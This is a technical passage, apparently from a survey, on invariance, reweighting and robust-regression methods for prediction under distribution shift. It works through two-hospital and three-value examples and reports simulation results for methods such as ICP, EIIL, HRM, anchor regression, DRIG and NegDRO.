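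The two approaches can also disagree about a feature that affects only the spread of the target. Let Y = X1 + noise, where X2 determines the size of the noise. X2 does not change the average of Y, so stable learning drops it and keeps X1. But if the distribution of X2 differs across environments, so does the distribution of the error from regressing Y on X1. A criterion that requires the same error distribution in every environment therefore rejects {X1}, whereas EILLS accepts it because it compares only coefficients.

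### The three-value example

Without anti-causal features, the two approaches can agree. In the three-value example, where Y = S + S² and V equals S² with probability 0.9, reweighting gives V a coefficient of zero. An invariance method needs a second environment, so suppose V equals S² with probability 0.6 there.

| Features | Coefficients, probability 0.9 | Error | Coefficients, probability 0.6 | Error |
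|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.889 | – | 0.889 |
| S | 1 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.222 |
| V | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.179 | 0.881 |
| S and V | 1, 0.766 | 0.086 | 1, 0.179 | 0.214 |

V's coefficient falls from 0.766 to 0.179, while S alone keeps a coefficient of 1 and the same error. A method that selects the most predictive invariant set therefore returns S, as reweighting does.

ICP returns no features because the empty set is also invariant and shares no features with {S}. The empty set is invariant because Y is 0 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 in both environments. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that leaving out a true predictor break invariance in at least one environment. More environments can also help. In several two-feature cases that Wu and colleagues simulated, two sets were invariant across two environments,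 but only one remained invariant when a third environment was added.

The obvious third environment, however, would not help linear ICP. Suppose that in this environment S is 0 half the time, and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each. The average of Y falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which rules out the empty set. But in the regression on S, the constant falls by the same amount and the error rises from 0.222 to 0.25, so {S} fails too. A test that compares the whole distribution of Y given S would accept {S}, because S determines Y completely. It would also accept {S, V}, because V adds nothing once we know S, and ICP would therefore report S. Reweighting and linear invariance methods thus both drop V because they fit a straight line to a curved relation.

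### Artificial environments from one dataset

*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its method starts with a single dataset and draws many random weighting functions of the features. Each weighted version of the data serves as an artificial environment, and an IRM-style penalty favours features whose coefficients vary little across these environments. The algorithm draws new weights at every optimization step because an unstable feature may look stable by chance in a small number of draws.

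In the three-value example, one draw gives a weight of 4 to records where V differs from S², and 2/3 to the others. V then equals S² in 60% of the weighted data, which reproduces the second environment exactly. Other draws also change the coefficient of S. If the weights give the values 1, 0 and −1 of S shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the regression on S alone has a coefficient of 1.2.

For this reason, He and colleagues prove only that the stable feature's coefficient varies less than the unstable one's. They assume that the weights leave the features' variances and covariances unchanged, and that the part of Y that the linear model misses has a steadier covariance with the stable feature than with the unstable one. The second assumption is close to the conclusion, because once the features' variances and covariances are fixed, the coefficients can change only through the features' covariances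 with that part of Y.

In one simulation with 10 features and 1,000 training records, random sample weighting had an average squared error of about 0.42 over ten test environments, compared with 0.52 for DWR, 0.58 for ordinary least squares and 0.59 for SRDO. Its worst error was about 0.6, compared with 1.15 for least squares. These simulations contained only covariate shift.

When that assumption fails, using artificial environments can be worse than using none. In hospital A, every weighting of the features leaves the coefficients of X1 and X2 at 0.5 each, so the set with the lab reading looks stable. X1 alone looks unstable, because weights that make the two features independent lower its coefficient from 1 to 0.5. An invariance method would then reject X1 alone, even though it is the true cause, and select the set with the lab reading.

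### Inferring environments from pooled data

Often the data do come from several environments, but nobody recorded which record came from where. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), describes a method known as EIIL that tries to recover a useful division:

1. Train an ordinary model on the pooled data.
2. Keep this reference model fixed, and divide the records into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
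3. Train a new model with an invariance method on these two environments.

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST, where a model must tell low handwritten digits from high ones and each digit is in one of two colours. 25% of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of the test data. An ordinary model relied on colour and reached 13.8% accuracy on the test data. IRM reached 65.5% with the true environment labels, and EIIL reached 68.4% without them.

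EIIL can do better than the true environment labels because it can separate the records where colour agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. These two groups differ much more than the true environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. This works only if the reference model relies on the unstable feature. When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model used shape and EIIL failed.

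Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM) also looks for environments that differ more than the recorded ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) motivate it with photographs of cats and dogs, each with a background and a photographer's signature. In both recorded environments, 90% of the animals in water are cats, so the background looks stable. But each environment is a mixture of two sources. In one source every animal in water is a cat, and in the other every animal in water is a dog. Separating the sources would reveal that the background is unreliable. HRM alternates between two tasks:

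1. Group the records into clusters, each with its own regression of the target on the features that currently look unstable. At the start, this means all features.
2. Treat the clusters as environments, and use an invariance penalty to select stable features. The remaining features go into the next round of clustering.

Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) assumes that the relation between unstable features and the target varies strongly within the data. Liu and colleagues proved that the right environments lead to the right features, and that, given the right features, some optimal clustering yields suitable environments. These results don't prove that HRM reaches either from a poor start. In a simulation with an anti-causal feature, HRM's error stayed between 0.315 and 0.321 across seven test environments, while ordinary least squares had errors of 0.42 to 0.69 and IRM with the true environment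 labels had errors of 0.33 to 0.39. A single round of HRM, without the feedback, had errors above 1.1. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method to features learned by neural networks.

### Splits that depend on the target

Both EIIL and HRM use the target when they assign records to environments, which can make a true cause look unstable. Suppose a split puts every patient whose severity exceeds X1 in one environment and all others in a second. Because this sorts patients by the noise in their severity, the constant is about 0.8 in the first environment and −0.8 in the second, even though the slope on X1 is 1 in both.

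*Decorr* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a greater problem for noisy tables than for images, which usually contain most of the information about their labels. Its method creates environments using only the features. It selects a subset of records in which the features are nearly uncorrelated, makes this the first environment, and repeats the search on the remaining records if it needs more than two. IRM or REx then runs on these environments.

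In a simulation where the linear model omitted the product of three features, Decorr with IRM lowered the test error from 2.24 for least squares to 1.85. Fitting least squares to the nearly uncorrelated subset alone gave 2.11, so most of the gain came from the invariance penalty. Decorr did not consistently beat simpler splits. With a different omitted term, IRM had a test error of 2.12 on Decorr's environments and 2.00 on those from k-means, which groups records with similar features. Decorr with REx had the lowest error in that case, at 1.64.

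Decorr shares some weaknesses with reweighting. In the three-value example, it has no correlation to remove because S and V are already uncorrelated. In hospital A, any split of the data based only on the features leaves the coefficients at 0.5 and 0.5, so the lab reading stays in the model.

An analyst can at least check that a constructed split is related to the features. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires the environment label and some feature to share at least 0.05 nats of mutual information, a measure that is zero when two variables are independent. The environments it constructed had values from 0.40 to 0.63. This check rules out purely random splits, but a split can pass it and still be useless. For example, splitting the three-value data by V gives 0.66 nats, but V is then constant within each environment, so it has no coefficient to compare.

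### What pooled data cannot reveal

No clustering method can solve the problem in general. In *ZIN* (2022), Lin, Tan and colleagues gave a counterexample with a yes-or-no target Y, two yes-or-no features and two environments of equal size. There are two possible explanations of the data:

- X1 causes Y and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. X2 is an effect of Y and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
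- X2 causes Y and agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments. X1 is an effect of Y and agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

In the pooled data, X1 agrees with Y 75% of the time and X2 85% of the time under either explanation. All the joint probabilities match too, so even unlimited pooled data can't show which feature is stable. The stable feature is easy to identify with environment labels.

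Lin and colleagues also built a version of Colored MNIST that follows the second explanation, with colour as the stable feature and shape as the unstable one. In their tests, EIIL scored 67.2% on the original dataset but 17.8% on the new version, while IRM with the true labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL's success on the original thus depended on its assumption that the more predictive feature is the unstable one.

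The problem is not special to this example. Lin and colleagues proved that whenever unstable features are related to the target, a different causal process with different invariant features can produce the same pooled data. The records from hospital A are another case. If all quantities are normally distributed, exactly the same data would arise if the lab reading were the cause and X1 the effect, with

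- Y = (2/3) · X2 + noise of variance 2/3
- X1 = Y/2 + noise of variance 1/2.

No algorithm could learn from these records alone that it should drop X2.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a similar argument for graph data, such as molecules. It proposes an extra assumption that whichever part of the graph predicts the label better, the stable or the unstable, does so in every environment. Merging the environments then doesn't change which part predicts better. Stable learning instead assumes covariate shift. It can work with one dataset because it looks for the features that determine the average of Y, whether or not they are causes.

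*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that, even with labels, recovering the stable part of the data is statistically impossible if the environments are too alike. Its sufficient condition for recovery requires that differences between environments expose every unstable combination of features.

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, replaces the missing labels with an auxiliary variable Z, such as the date or place of each record. It learns a division into environments that depends only on Z, together with a model that minimizes

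total error + λ · Σₖ [error of the shared predictor in environment k − error of the best separate predictor in environment k].

The method chooses the division that makes the sum largest, to expose any feature whose relation to the target varies with Z. This finds the right features only if Z adds no information about the target once we know the stable features, and if every unstable feature's relation to the target differs across some division based on Z. In the hospital example, the date of each lab test would work as Z if the laboratory replaced its equipment at some point and the relation between X1 and severity stayed the same throughout. A cause or an effect of severity would not work, and neither would assigning each record freely, as EIIL does.

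In a simulation where an unstable feature changed over time, ZIN with time as Z reached 87.5% average accuracy, close to IRM with the true labels (87.6%) and well above an ordinary model (75.4%). The choice of Z also mattered on satellite data, where models had to identify land cover types in Africa after training on other continents. An ordinary model reached 58.3%, while ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z but only 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

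## Trading invariance against accuracy

In the two-hospital example, whether to drop the lab reading depended on how much new hospitals might differ from the known ones. Statisticians make this precise by specifying a range of possible environments and choosing the formula with the smallest worst-case error, where a formula's worst-case error is its largest error in any environment in that range.

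### Unlimited changes favour the causes

In the two-hospital example, let b₁ be the coefficient on the cause X1 and b₂ the coefficient on the lab reading X2. If X1 has variance v and the lab's noise has variance u, the error is

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² · v + (1 − b₂)² + b₂² · u.

If u has no upper limit, the error can be arbitrarily large unless b₂ is 0. If v has no upper limit either, b₁ + b₂ must also equal 1 to keep the error bounded. The only formula with a finite worst-case error therefore uses X1 alone with a coefficient of 1, and its error is 1 in every hospital.

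Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) give the general result for linear systems in *Anchor regression*. If new environments may include any intervention on the features but none on the target, the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case error. One such intervention sets each feature to an independent random value with very large variance. Features that were effects of the target then no longer depend on it, so they carry no information about it, but the target still depends on its causes. Any deviation from the causal coefficients adds error that grows with the variance of the features, while the causal coefficients leave only the target's own noise.

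The result does not cover changes in a hidden confounder. In the earlier example with X = U + noise and Y = X + U + noise, suppose U and both noise terms have variance 1, and a new environment raises the average of U by t. The true effect of X on Y is 1, and predicting with that coefficient gives an error of 2 + t². The least-squares coefficient of 1.5 gives 1.5 + t²/4, which is smaller for every t. A coefficient of 2 gives an error of 2 whatever t is, because raising U by 1 raises X by 1 and Y by 2. So the coefficient whose error stays constant under this change is not the causal one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues studied a similar system and found that the true effect predicted worse than least squares at every size of shift.

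### The break-even point

Laboratory noise has limits in practice, so the causal formula may protect against noise levels that no hospital has. We can calculate how noisy a new lab must be before pooled least squares does worse than using X1 alone.

With equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, pooled least squares gives the same coefficients as a single hospital whose noise variance ū is the average of the two, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The best weight on the lab reading is w = 1/(1 + ū) = 2/7, which leaves 5/7 for X1. In a new hospital with noise variance u, the error is

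(5/7)² + (2/7)² · u = 25/49 + (4/49) · u.

This equals 1, the error of X1 alone, at u = 6. The general threshold takes three steps:

1. The formula with weight w beats X1 alone if (1 − w)² + w²u < 1.
2. Expanding the square and dividing by w² gives u < 2/w − 1.
3. For pooled least squares 1/w = 1 + ū, so the condition is u < 2ū + 1.

A new lab's noise variance can therefore be more than twice the average of the known labs before dropping the reading reduces the error. Because the error rises linearly with u, the same threshold applies to the average of u over many new hospitals. If their noise variances average 2.5, as in the training data, pooled least squares has an average error of 0.71, even if it does badly in a few of them.

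The threshold also shows that varied training data make pooled least squares safer. In Pfister and colleagues' toy model, where each environment shifts the readings by a constant, the pooled coefficient on the reading is 1/(2 + s²), where s² is the shifts' variance. The coefficient is 0.5 without shifts and 0.1 when s² is 8. Pfister and colleagues proved for a class of linear systems that the coefficients of unstable features approach zero as the differences between training environments grow without limit, though some weight remains when the differences are of ordinary size.

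An analyst who knows an upper limit U on the noise u can improve on both formulas. The weight w = 1/(1 + U) gives the smallest worst-case error, U/(1 + U). Ignoring the lab reading gives an error of 1, so for any finite U, giving the reading this weight has a lower worst-case error than ignoring it. The gain may be tiny, since the worst-case error is 0.9 when U = 9 and 0.99 when U = 99.

### Stable features that are not causes

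Some effects of the target are as reliable as its causes. Suppose that both hospitals also send a sample to the same central laboratory, which returns a reading X3 = Y + noise of variance 1. X3 is an effect of severity, but its mechanism is the same in both hospitals. A regression on X1 and X3 has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and an error of 0.5 in both hospitals. Leaving out X3 because it is not a cause would double the error without making the regression more stable, provided that all new hospitals use the central laboratory too.

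Pfister and colleagues call the best set of this kind the stable blanket. To find it from a known causal graph:

1. Remove every direct effect of the target that the environments intervene on, along with everything that this effect influences.
2. From the remaining features, keep the smallest set that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target.

The resulting stable blanket contains the target's parents, its remaining direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. In the example, step 1 removes X2, and the stable blanket is {X1, X3}. If a patient's hydration also influenced X3, hydration would belong to the stable blanket because knowing it makes X3 easier to interpret, even though it neither causes severity nor results from it.

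If the environments include no interventions on the features, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set that contains all the information the features hold about the target. If they include interventions on every feature, the stable blanket contains only the target's causal parents. Pfister and colleagues proved that predicting from the stable blanket gives the smallest average squared error among all feature sets for which the average of the target given those features is the same in every environment.

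Their method, stabilized regression, looks for such sets without a causal graph:

1. Fit a regression for each feature set.
2. Test whether the relation is the same in all environments, and discard sets with a p-value below a cutoff, which was 0.01 in their simulations.
3. Among the sets that remain, keep those that predict about as well as the best one. Resampling the data shows how large a difference could arise by chance.
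4. Average the predictions of the regressions that are left, with equal weights.

Steps 3 and 4 distinguish the method from ICP. If the hospitals differ only in their labs, ICP selects no features because the empty set passes the invariance test, whereas stabilized regression discards the empty set because it predicts poorly. Averaging limits the damage from a single wrong test result. Trying every set becomes impractical above about 15 features, so Pfister and colleagues first select promising features and then sample combinations of them.

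### When people react to the formula

People can sometimes change the features a formula uses to predict their outcomes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives the example of an insurer that prices car policies by predicted risk, using the car's colour and number of safety features. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, but choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

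The paper models this as a game in which a leader publishes a formula and a follower responds by changing some features. The leader knows which features the follower can change, but not necessarily what the follower wants. For any given change, the stable blanket has the smallest error among all predictors that avoid the effects of the target that the follower can change and everything downstream of them. Its error is therefore never larger than that of a predictor using the causal parents under the same change.

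But the follower may respond differently to different formulas. The paper proves that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents for two kinds of follower. One wants to maximize the leader's error. The other wants to raise or lower the average prediction, but incurs a penalty that doesn't depend on the formula. In the second case, the average prediction from any invariant set equals the true average of the target after the change. The follower therefore gains equally from a given change under both formulas and has no reason to respond differently. For followers with other aims, the parents can do better.

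The stable blanket does better than the parents but is not necessarily the best choice overall. It has the smallest worst-case error among all predictors if the follower can make the manipulable features add no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. In the two-hospital example this requires unlimited lab noise, since the earlier calculation showed that the reading keeps some predictive value under any finite limit.

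A counterexample shows why the condition matters. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let X2 be an effect of Y that the follower can manipulate. X1 equals Y when X2 is 0 and differs from Y 10% of the time when X2 is 1. The stable blanket is empty because it excludes even X1, which the follower can influence only weakly, through X2. A predictor restricted to the stable blanket therefore always predicts 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses X1 and X2 has an average squared error of at most 0.09, whatever the follower does to X2.

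### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression doesn't choose between keeping and dropping a feature. It adjusts the coefficients according to how large a shift the analyst wants to guard against. An anchor is a variable, such as an environment label or a date, that may influence the features, the target or hidden variables, but that none of them influences. With environment labels as the anchor, the method minimizes

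E[(R − R̄ᵉ)²] + γ · E[(R̄ᵉ)²],

where R = Y − βᵀX is the residual and R̄ᵉ is the mean residual in the record's environment. For a continuous anchor, the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor takes the place of R̄ᵉ. The problem remains ordinary least squares on transformed data. For each variable, the analyst keeps every record's deviation from its environment's mean, multiplies that mean by √γ, and adds the two together.

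Varying the penalty γ gives three familiar methods. At γ = 0, the fit uses only differences within environments. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is pooled least squares. As γ goes to infinity, the result approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation in the features that the anchor produces. Instrumental variables regression recovers causal effects despite hidden confounders if the anchor influences the target only through the features and shifts the features in enough different ways.

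Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrated this with a system in which A is −1 or 1 with equal chance, a hidden H and all noise terms have variance 1, and

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise.

For this system, the anchor regression coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table gives its error in a new environment where a shift of fixed size replaces A.

| Method | Coefficient on X | Error, no shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
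|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within environments (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Pooled least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The true effect is 1, and it gives the best predictions of the four only under the largest shift.

The method's objective equals the worst-case error over a specific range of shifts, provided the system is linear and the anchor changes only averages. These shifts have the same directions as the differences between training environments, and their squared size can be up to γ times as large. In the example, γ = 5 covers shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. The equality also holds for shifts in the target and in hidden variables, as long as the anchor also moved them during training. In the earlier example with U, if the environments differ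 only in the average of U, the coefficient approaches 2 as γ grows. This value withstands further shifts in U, but it is not the causal effect.

No one can tell from the training data how large future shifts will be, so choosing γ requires outside knowledge. Pfister and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear systems, drawing the shifts from a range ten times wider in the test environments than in training. They chose γ by cross-validation, leaving out one training environment at a time and testing the formula on it. Where the stable blanket differed from the Markov blanket, anchor regression failed to protect against the larger shifts. Stabilized regression did better, and also predicted more accurately than instrumental variables regression, whose estimates are noisier.

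### When only the variances change

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used anchor regression to improve predictions in unfamiliar hospitals. They write its objective as the pooled squared error plus γ − 1 times a penalty on each environment's mean residual. The penalty is zero in the two-hospital example because all quantities average zero in both hospitals, so every linear formula has a mean residual of zero in each. The coefficients therefore stay at 0.71 and 0.29 for every positive γ.

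Anchor regression would respond to a difference in calibration by putting less weight on the lab reading. If the readings were also 1 unit too low in hospital A and 1 unit too high in B, the weight would be 1/(3.5 + γ), which is 0.22 at γ = 1 and 0.07 at γ = 10.

The example is also a reason for caution about a diagnostic that Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed. Within their model, if anchor regression and least squares give the same coefficients, they have a causal interpretation. Here the two methods agree exactly, although the lab reading is not a cause. The hospitals differ in their variances, which the model doesn't allow.

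Distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), from Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, can use such differences. It works with second moments, the averages of squares and products, which reflect changes in both means and variances. One environment serves as the reference, and DRIG minimizes

error in the reference + γ · Σₑ ωᵉ · (error in e − error in the reference),

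where the weights ωᵉ add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares in the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled least squares.

In the two-hospital example, A is the reference because X1 and the lab noise both vary less there. With equal weights on the two hospitals, the objective equals the error in an imaginary hospital where X1 has variance 1 + 0.5γ and the lab noise has variance 1 + 1.5γ. DRIG thus extrapolates the difference between A and B and finds the best formula for that imaginary hospital. The formula's weight on the lab reading is 1/(2 + 1.5γ).

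| γ | Weight on lab reading | Error in A (u = 1) | Error in B (u = 4) | Error at u = 9 | Beats X1 alone if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 18 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Raising γ from 1 to 5 increases the error by 0.22 in hospital A but not noticeably in hospital B. It also triples the range of lab noise over which the formula predicts better than X1 alone.

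Shen and colleagues proved that DRIG has the smallest worst-case error over all environments whose noise has second moments no larger than those of the imaginary environment. DRIG and anchor regression are the same method when the environments differ only by shifts in their averages. When variances differ too, DRIG protects against more kinds of change than anchor regression does. As γ grows, DRIG approaches the causal coefficients if the environments change the features in enough ways and leave the target and the hidden variables alone. The worst-case guarantee for a finite γ doesn't need those conditions.

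DRIG needs a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moments in every direction. If hospital A had the narrower mix of patients but the less precise lab, neither hospital would qualify. Shen and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, which compares a group of mildly disturbed environments with a group of strongly disturbed ones.

Another version of the method uses records from the new site to choose γ. In the hospital example, even records without severity scores help, because the variance of the lab reading equals the variance of X1, plus 1, plus u. If X1 has variance 2 in the new hospital and the reading has variance 10, then u must be 7, which corresponds to γ = 4. This calculation assumes that the causal relations and the noise in severity are the same as before.

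### Allowing hidden confounders

A hidden confounder can bias the least-squares coefficient of a true cause. *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) therefore relies on the condition that the average product of each feature and the residual is the same in every environment, though not necessarily zero. Zhang and colleagues use the same condition in their version for hidden confounders.

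For one feature and two environments, the condition leads to

β = (difference in the average of X · Y) / (difference in the average of X²).

In the earlier example with U, U has variance 1 in both environments, and the noise in X has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The average of X² rises from 2 to 4, and the average of X · Y rises from 3 to 5. The estimate is the ratio of these increases, 2/2 = 1, which is the true effect, whereas least squares gives 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. The confounder adds the same amount to the average of X · Y in both environments, so subtracting one average from the other removes it.

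With several features, the formula becomes a system of linear equations, which can be solved without searching over feature sets. Unlike instrumental variables regression, Causal Dantzig doesn't require the features' averages to differ between environments, and two environments can be enough for any number of features. In a simulation with three features, a hidden confounder and 1,000 records per environment, it estimated effects of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, where the true effects were 0, 1 and 0. It also tolerates random measurement error in the features, as long as the error has the same distribution in every environment.

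In return, Causal Dantzig restricts how environments may differ. Each environment can only add something to the features, such as a shift or extra noise. The addition must be uncorrelated with the noise already there, including the influence of hidden confounders, and it must never act directly on the target. All the coefficients in the system must stay the same. Two variations on the example with U show what happens otherwise:

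- If the variance of U rises from 1 to 3 and the noise in X stays at 1, the estimate is 2 instead of 1.
- If the second environment is an experiment that sets X at random with variance 4, the estimate is 0.5. The experiment replaces the influence of U on X instead of adding to it. Least squares on the experimental data alone would give the correct answer.

ICP allows both replacement of a mechanism and changed coefficients among the features, but it assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

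Negative-weight distributionally robust optimization (NegDRO), from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, compares errors instead of products. It builds on group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the error in the worst environment. NegDRO minimizes the largest weighted sum of the environments' errors, where the weights must add up to 1 but may be as low as −γ. With two environments, the weight 1 + γ goes to the larger error and −γ to the smaller, so the objective is

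larger error + γ · (larger error − smaller error).

As γ grows, the method comes to select the formula with the smallest error among those that predict equally well in every environment. In the example with U, where the noise in X has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, only the true coefficient of 1 gives equal errors.

The two methods can give different answers. The table compares their answers for variants of the two-hospital example, assuming unlimited data and a very large γ for NegDRO.

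| How the hospitals differ | Causal Dantzig: coefficients on X1 and X2 | NegDRO: coefficients on X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| B has more mixed patients and a cruder lab | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B has more mixed patients, A has the cruder lab | 1, 0 | 0.66, 0.125 |
| Only the labs differ | undetermined, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only the patients differ | any pair that adds up to 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Causal Dantzig leaves coefficients undetermined in the last two rows because it needs every feature to receive an intervention in at least one environment. Any of its solutions still predicts equally well in new environments that change only the features already changed in training. NegDRO finds the causal formula only if that formula has the smallest error among all formulas whose errors are equal across environments. Causal Dantzig does better in the second row, where NegDRO fails because the formula that REx also ranks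 above X1 alone has a smaller error. Wang and colleagues guarantee that NegDRO succeeds under conditions that make the causal formula the only one with equal errors, and they describe these conditions as weaker than those of Causal Dantzig. In the third row, NegDRO finds X1 even though every formula without the lab reading has equal errors, while Causal Dantzig leaves the coefficient on X1 undetermined.

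NegDRO also requires additive changes and target noise with the same variance in every environment. Zhang and colleagues point out that both methods assume a linear causal model for the whole system, while EILLS and ICP need a model only for the target. The stronger assumptions make the computation easier. Negative weights make NegDRO's objective nonconvex, but Wang and colleagues proved that under their conditions every point where gradient descent can settle is a global minimum. In their experiments, ICP and EILLS took more than half an hour with 25 features.

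Finding the true effect despite a confounder still doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the example with U, where the noise in X has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, pooled least squares gives a coefficient of 1.33 and errors of 1.56 and 1.78, while the true coefficient has an error of 2 in both. Pooled least squares predicts better unless the noise variance in a new environment exceeds 5, which is again twice the training average plus 1.

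## Experiments in which the true causes are known

With most real data, nobody knows which features a method should choose. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation for the target and therefore knows its causes and their coefficients. The researcher also decides how the environments differ, which can determine in advance which method does well.

### Reweighting against ordinary regression

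Shen and colleagues tested SRDO, which uses a classifier to find its weights, on ten normally distributed features in five pairs. In the main experiment, the two features in each pair had a correlation of 0.8 across 1,000 training records. They compared SRDO with least squares, the lasso and three variants of the lasso for correlated features, testing each method on new datasets whose correlations varied. When the correlation in the test data was as strong as in training, all the methods did about equally well. As it moved away from the training value, the other methods' errors rose quickly, while SRDO's stayed steadier.

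The table shows the results for other correlations and sample sizes. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, and noise alone makes it 1. The numbers are averages over the test environments, with the standard deviation between environments in brackets.

| Training data | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, correlation 0.5 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
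| 1,000 records, correlation 0.7 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 1,000 records, correlation 0.9 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 500 records, correlation 0.9 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 2,000 records, correlation 0.9 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 10,000 records, correlation 0.9 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

SRDO helps more when the features are more strongly correlated, but with 500 records its average error is no lower than that of least squares. The lasso and its variants stayed within 0.02 of least squares throughout. By the earlier calculation, the weights that make normally distributed features with these correlations fully independent have an infinite average square, so SRDO's classifier can only have found less extreme weights.

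The design has a flaw that makes these gains hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues added a term to the target that the linear model was supposed to miss, but they defined it as a weighted sum of the features, so a linear model can fit it exactly. Least squares then finds the true coefficients plus the weights in that sum, and reweighting by the features should give the same answer on average. Yet with 10,000 records and a correlation of 0.9, the absolute errors in the coefficients added up to 3.168 for least squares and 2.762 for SRDO. The theory behind SRDO doesn't explain this difference. The extra term must also have changed between training and test data, because otherwise least squares would have had an error close to 1. The simulation therefore changes both the distribution of the features and the target's relation to them.

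Yu and colleagues used a cleaner design to test SVI, which combines reweighting with feature selection. Five stable features have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and five unstable ones have correlations of 0.1. The target is the sum of a weighted sum of the stable features, the product S1 · S2 · S3, and noise. Every method fits a linear formula, which can't represent the product.

The simulation makes one unstable feature, V, misleading by keeping each record with probability r^(−5D), where D is the distance between V and the target's value without noise. With r = 2.5, it keeps 63% of the records where D is 0.1 but only 1% of those where D is 1, so V follows the target closely in the training data. In some test environments the selection is reversed, and V is high where the target is low. The shift is purely a covariate shift because the selection depends only on the features.

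The next table gives the average error over the test environments, with the worst error in brackets.

| Method | 1,000 records | 1,500 records | 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 (0.572) | 0.411 (0.531) | 0.428 (0.554) |
| Feature selection without weights | 0.498 (0.694) | 0.435 (0.579) | 0.471 (0.635) |
| DWR | 0.586 (0.676) | 0.565 (0.666) | 0.421 (0.475) |
| SRDO | 0.601 (0.698) | 0.611 (0.690) | 0.433 (0.499) |
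| SVI | 0.356 (0.415) | 0.369 (0.430) | 0.357 (0.380) |

With 1,000 records, DWR's errors varied about half as much between environments as those of least squares. But DWR's average error was higher than the worst error of least squares, so its stability was no reason to prefer it. With 2,000 records, DWR and SRDO had about the same average error as least squares and a lower worst error. SVI did best at every sample size. It needed both selection and weights, and selection without weights did worse than least squares.

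Yu and colleagues also generated a target with a neural network of 100 hidden units and fitted it with a network of only 10. With 25,000 records and r = 2.2, the ordinary network had an average error of 0.498. SRDO reduced this only to 0.469, while the nonlinear version of SVI reduced it to 0.126. Most of that improvement came from feature selection, which alone reduced the error to 0.208.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* uses a similar simulation in which a fifth of the features become misleading. It averages ten sets of weights for each method. In the table below, each arrow points from the average error without weight averaging to the average error with it. In the first two rows, the correlations are 0.9 among the stable features and 0.1 among the unstable ones. In the last two rows, they are 0.7 in both groups.

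| Training data | Least squares | DWR | SRDO | SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, r = 2.1 | 0.393 | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.359 |
| 15,000 records, r = 2.1 | 0.382 | 0.391 → 0.375 | 0.428 → 0.418 | 0.409 → 0.340 |
| 1,000 records, r = 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.861 → 0.853 | 0.488 → 0.465 | 0.706 → 0.653 |
| 2,000 records, r = 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.682 → 0.563 | 0.496 → 0.488 | 0.458 → 0.439 |

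Averaging helped in every case, but it didn't always bring the error below that of least squares. The ranking of the methods also changed. In the third row, SRDO did best and SVI did worse than least squares, apparently because strong correlations among the unstable features make it harder for SVI to pick the right features.

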